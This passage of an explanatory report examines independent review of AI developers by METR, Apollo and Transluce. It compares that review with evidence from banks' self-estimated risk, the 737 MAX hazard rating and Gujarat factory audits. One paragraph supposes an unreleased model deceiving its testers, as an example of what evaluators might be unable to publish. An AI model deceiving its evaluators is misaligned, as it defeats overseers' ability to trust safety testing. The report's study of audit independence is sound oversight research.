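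Reviewers can have social as well as financial ties to developers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social connections to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from some of those companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But the people who know enough to test these models mostly come from a small field, and a rule against all social ties would exclude many of them. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because even completely independent reviewers could lose their access after an unwelcome report.

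Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports offers some protection, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) treats it as the central feature of the arrangement. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI does not allow redactions solely to hide an unfavourable finding, so Apollo can object to them. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its right to explain publicly what it could not examine is also an essential part of the agreement.

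Transluce's agreement is more restrictive about unreleased models. If Transluce's staff found in January that a model used only inside OpenAI was deceiving its testers, they could not publish that result. They could report it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive their full findings. The committee sits above OpenAI's management and could act on the result, but outsiders would have to rely on it to do so.

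The Hugging Face investigation had fewer restrictions in practice. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company twice invited them back to fill gaps in their evidence. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. METR also disclosed that, while drafting, its staff considered that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some editorial decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but reviewers who need the company's permission to return have a reason to soften criticism even when nobody asks them to.

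## Evidence from banking, aircraft certification and pollution audits

Outside reviewers have examined only a handful of AI models, most for a few weeks. Banks, aircraft makers and factories have a longer history of rating their own risks or paying others to do it. In each of these fields, people have compared the ratings with what happened later or with independent measurements.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

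A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that the shareholders bear the first losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the first international standard, Basel I of 1988, an ordinary company loan of €100 required €8 of capital, however safe the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, lets a bank use its own models instead. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default within the next year, and a formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement. A lower estimate lowers the requirement, so the bank can lend more with the same capital.

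Bank supervisors watch this process more closely than most authorities watch the self-tiering of AI. German banks had to use a model internally for at least three years before the supervisor would approve it, and then validate it every year.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) relies on the fact that banks moved to the new system one loan portfolio at a time. Suppose a company borrows from two large banks. The supervisor has approved the first bank's model, so that bank's estimate determines its capital requirement. The second bank is still waiting for approval, so its estimate has no effect on its capital requirement. Both banks are estimating the chance that the same company will default within a year, so their estimates should be similar.

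Across the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach, risk estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than other estimates for the same company in the same year. For a typical borrower, a gap of that size cuts the capital requirement from about €6 to €5.20 per €100 of unsecured loan.

The estimates were also too low compared with actual defaults, in every year from 2008 to 2012. The error was largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest:

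| Estimated chance of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required per €100 | Capital if based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By a rough calculation, with accurate estimates the banks would have had to hold another €34.7 billion, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans.

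Honest error alone would not explain the pattern of mistakes. Banks with little capital to spare gave the same company lower risk estimates than better-capitalised banks did. The bias was reversed among loans from the best-capitalised banks. Banks also charged more interest on loans whose risk estimates determined how much capital they had to hold, which suggests that they knew these loans were no safer than the others.

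Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new system, the banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers. Supervisors would probably have noticed such a change. The banks underestimated risk more in loans made after the reform. One fairly innocent explanation is that a bank tends to win the customers its own model rates too favourably, so its estimates for new customers are too low even if nobody intends it. Supervisors had approved all of these models, but they had hundreds to check, looked at them one at a time and could not see the interest rates the banks charged.

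### Different banks, same loan

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates from 2010 to 2013. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it.

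Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. Each percentage point less in a bank's main capital ratio went with estimates that were 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7%. The link was stronger for privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. It also held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, so it does not just reflect some banks always being more relaxed about risk.

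This study did not use actual defaults, so it shows that the banks disagreed but not which were right. Other research suggests that incentives explain only part of the disagreement. Federal Reserve Board researchers found large differences between nine banks' default estimates, but only a few banks were consistently above or consistently below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links the differences to banks' credit models and private information as well as their incentives.

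The two main studies also differ on where the bias is largest. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found it among riskier ones. Both teams attribute their result to the shape of the formula that turns estimates into capital. The results may be compatible, because the studies used different benchmarks, but an explanation that fits opposite patterns deserves some caution. Both studies still found that banks report less risk when they gain more from doing so.

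### What AI regulators could borrow from the bank studies

The German comparison would work for AI wherever people rate the same system both when the rating has consequences and when it doesn't. The Dutch survey of 2024, for example, recorded expected tiers years before the EU's high-risk duties apply. If the Court of Audit asked again in 2028, a fall in the ratings of unchanged systems would suggest, but not prove, that the duties had influenced the ratings, because organisations will also have learned more about the law by then. The American comparison needs several organisations to rate one tool for the same use, as two Department of Justice offices appear to have done with PATTERN.

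Regulators responded to the banks' low estimates partly by limiting how much a model could lower the capital requirement. Reforms agreed in 2017 raised the minimum default probability that banks could report, and stopped a bank's total requirement from falling below a set percentage of the requirement under the standard method. The AI Act sets a similar limit by allowing no exemption for listed systems that profile people.

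### The 737 MAX and the "major" hazard

Aircraft certification uses tiers more like those for AI. A manufacturer lists the ways a system could fail and classes each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines the safety requirements for the equipment and for the crew's procedures and training. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the manufacturer's assessment but also delegates some of its own certification work to the manufacturer's employees.

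The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. A reading from just one of the two angle sensors could activate MCAS.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, says that Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight. This rating meant that the failure should be a remote possibility and could reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload. Boeing therefore had to show that each system supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard, not the stricter ones for a hazardous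 or catastrophic one.

The rating depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would quickly recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls and follow a memorised procedure to shut it off. It tested this by moving the tail in a flight simulator and watching pilots respond. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have made the control column vibrate and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. Pilots tried the new version in the simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

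A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down. On the Lion Air flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. A different crew had faced the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight, switched MCAS off after several activations and landed safely. Switching it off could therefore work, but none of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed.

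The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots, but it did not say which hazard class would have been right. Satcom Guru's specialist analysis, *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), argues for "hazardous". On earlier Boeing aircraft, pilots could stop an unwanted tail movement by pulling back on the control column. MCAS overrode that protection, so pilots also had to use a separate switch within about three seconds.

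Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the FAA's guidance, so a reviewer who checked only for compliance with it could have approved the rating. The NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers re-examine similar assumptions in all other American transport aircraft.

### Why the FAA did not catch the error

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, also examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's view that, with adequate oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". But the panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess it independently.

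According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, the panel found that Boeing's description of MCAS to the agency lacked full details of when the system activated and how far it could push the nose down. Bellamy (2019) reports that Boeing's engineers did not consider the system "new or novel". AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel also found "undue pressures" on some Boeing employees who did the delegated work.

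Many AI tiers depend on the same kind of assumption about people. Homeland Security, for example, assumes that officers will check the addresses ELITE finds. Boeing at least tested its assumption, although under conditions that were too easy. An American agency can opt out without testing whether its staff catch the AI's mistakes. Homeland Security could test this by inserting some wrong addresses and counting how many the officers notice.

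The aircraft case does not show how often self-assigned ratings are wrong. Investigators studied this rating because two aircraft had crashed, and manufacturers assign many others that nobody has reason to revisit. Satcom Guru notes that the older assumption about stopping a runaway tail had served Boeing well for 60 years. Aircraft also carry recorders that let investigators reconstruct what went wrong, whereas somebody who misuses an AI model may leave no usable record. Sensors break by accident, but an attacker looks for the weakest point in a system.

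### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The rules limited how long an auditor could keep the same client, and dishonest auditors could lose their licence. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, and factories paid around 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

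Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it and left the others under the old system. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
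- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' readings with independent ones.

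| | Factory chooses and pays | Assigned auditor, central fund, repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Independent dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust, when the true share was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from more honest firms joining the trial.

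About six months after the last audits, factories in the new group were also polluting less. Their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because the worst polluters had cut their water pollution. Some of this difference comes from a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so those factories had the most to gain from cleaning up.

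### Who pays the reviewer, and whether there is one

The trial, which is often relevant to arguments about independent AI audits, compared a weak form of outside review with a stronger one. Factories in both groups were supposed to have an outside auditor, so the trial cannot show whether the weak form was better than no review. Even auditors paid by the factories reported about 16% of readings as over the limit, compared with 44% in the independent checks, so their reports were badly biased but still disclosed some violations.

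The trial also did not isolate the effect of who pays, because it simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, the size of their fee and the risk of a repeat check. Duflo and colleagues argue that these parts depend on one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business, even with repeat checks. Some separate evidence supports rewarding accuracy, because reported pollution in the new group jumped when that rule began. But the rule applied to the whole group at once, so the researchers had no randomly assigned group without it for comparison.

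Other cases show that independent funding is not enough to make a review reliable. Boeing did not hire the FAA, German banks did not choose their supervisor, and New York's consumer department had no stake in the companies it reviewed, yet all three missed serious problems. METR's work inside Anthropic is unpaid, which avoids one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors, but no other team routinely rechecks a random sample of METR's findings.

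A trial could separate these effects for government AI. The White House budget office could randomly divide several hundred uses that agencies rate as not high-impact into three groups. The first would have no reviewer, the second a reviewer chosen and paid by the agency, and the third a reviewer assigned and paid by the budget office. A separate team would then rate all the uses blind. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of having a reviewer, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the reviewer's independence. Agencies report enough uses for such a trial, but there are too few frontier developers to run one on frontier AI. There are also too few organisations able to test frontier models, whereas Gujarat's trial had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year.

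### Counting defaults and counting catastrophes

Behn and colleagues could detect the banks' errors because defaults are fairly common and easy to record. The group of loans that looked safest contained about 59,500 yearly observations. The banks' average estimate of 0.06% implied about 36 defaults in this group, but the actual rate was 0.53%, or about 315 defaults, a difference too large to attribute to bad luck.

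Suppose instead that developers put the chance of a model causing a catastrophe at one in 10,000 per year, when the true figure is one in 1,000. If 100 such models run for a year, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 90%, compared with 99% if the developers were right. A year without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence for the lower figure. Waiting for more data is also a poor plan, because it means waiting for catastrophes to happen.

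Many government systems are closer to the banks' position, because their errors are common enough to measure. Within months, an agency can count errors such as the legitimate unemployment claims that California stopped after fraud screening, and it can break the counts down by tier. The obstacle is that agencies seldom publish these counts.

Researchers can measure what a frontier model is able to do instead of waiting for it to do harm, but repeating the measurement as a check is harder than it was in Gujarat, where the colleges used the same methods as the auditors and compared the result with a fixed legal limit. Scoring rules can change a result by a large multiple, as they did in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree far more than two people measuring dust from the same chimney, unless they agreed on the rules first.

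AI developers also have less time to gather evidence than banks did. A German bank needed three years' experience with a risk model before using it to set capital, and the companies it rated changed fairly slowly. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months. If a frontier developer had to collect three years of results before rating a model, hardly anybody would still be using that model when the rating was made. The research on banks took even longer. Basel II reached Germany in 2007, an early version of the study by Behn and colleagues appeared in 2014, and regulators agreed on the new floors in 2017.
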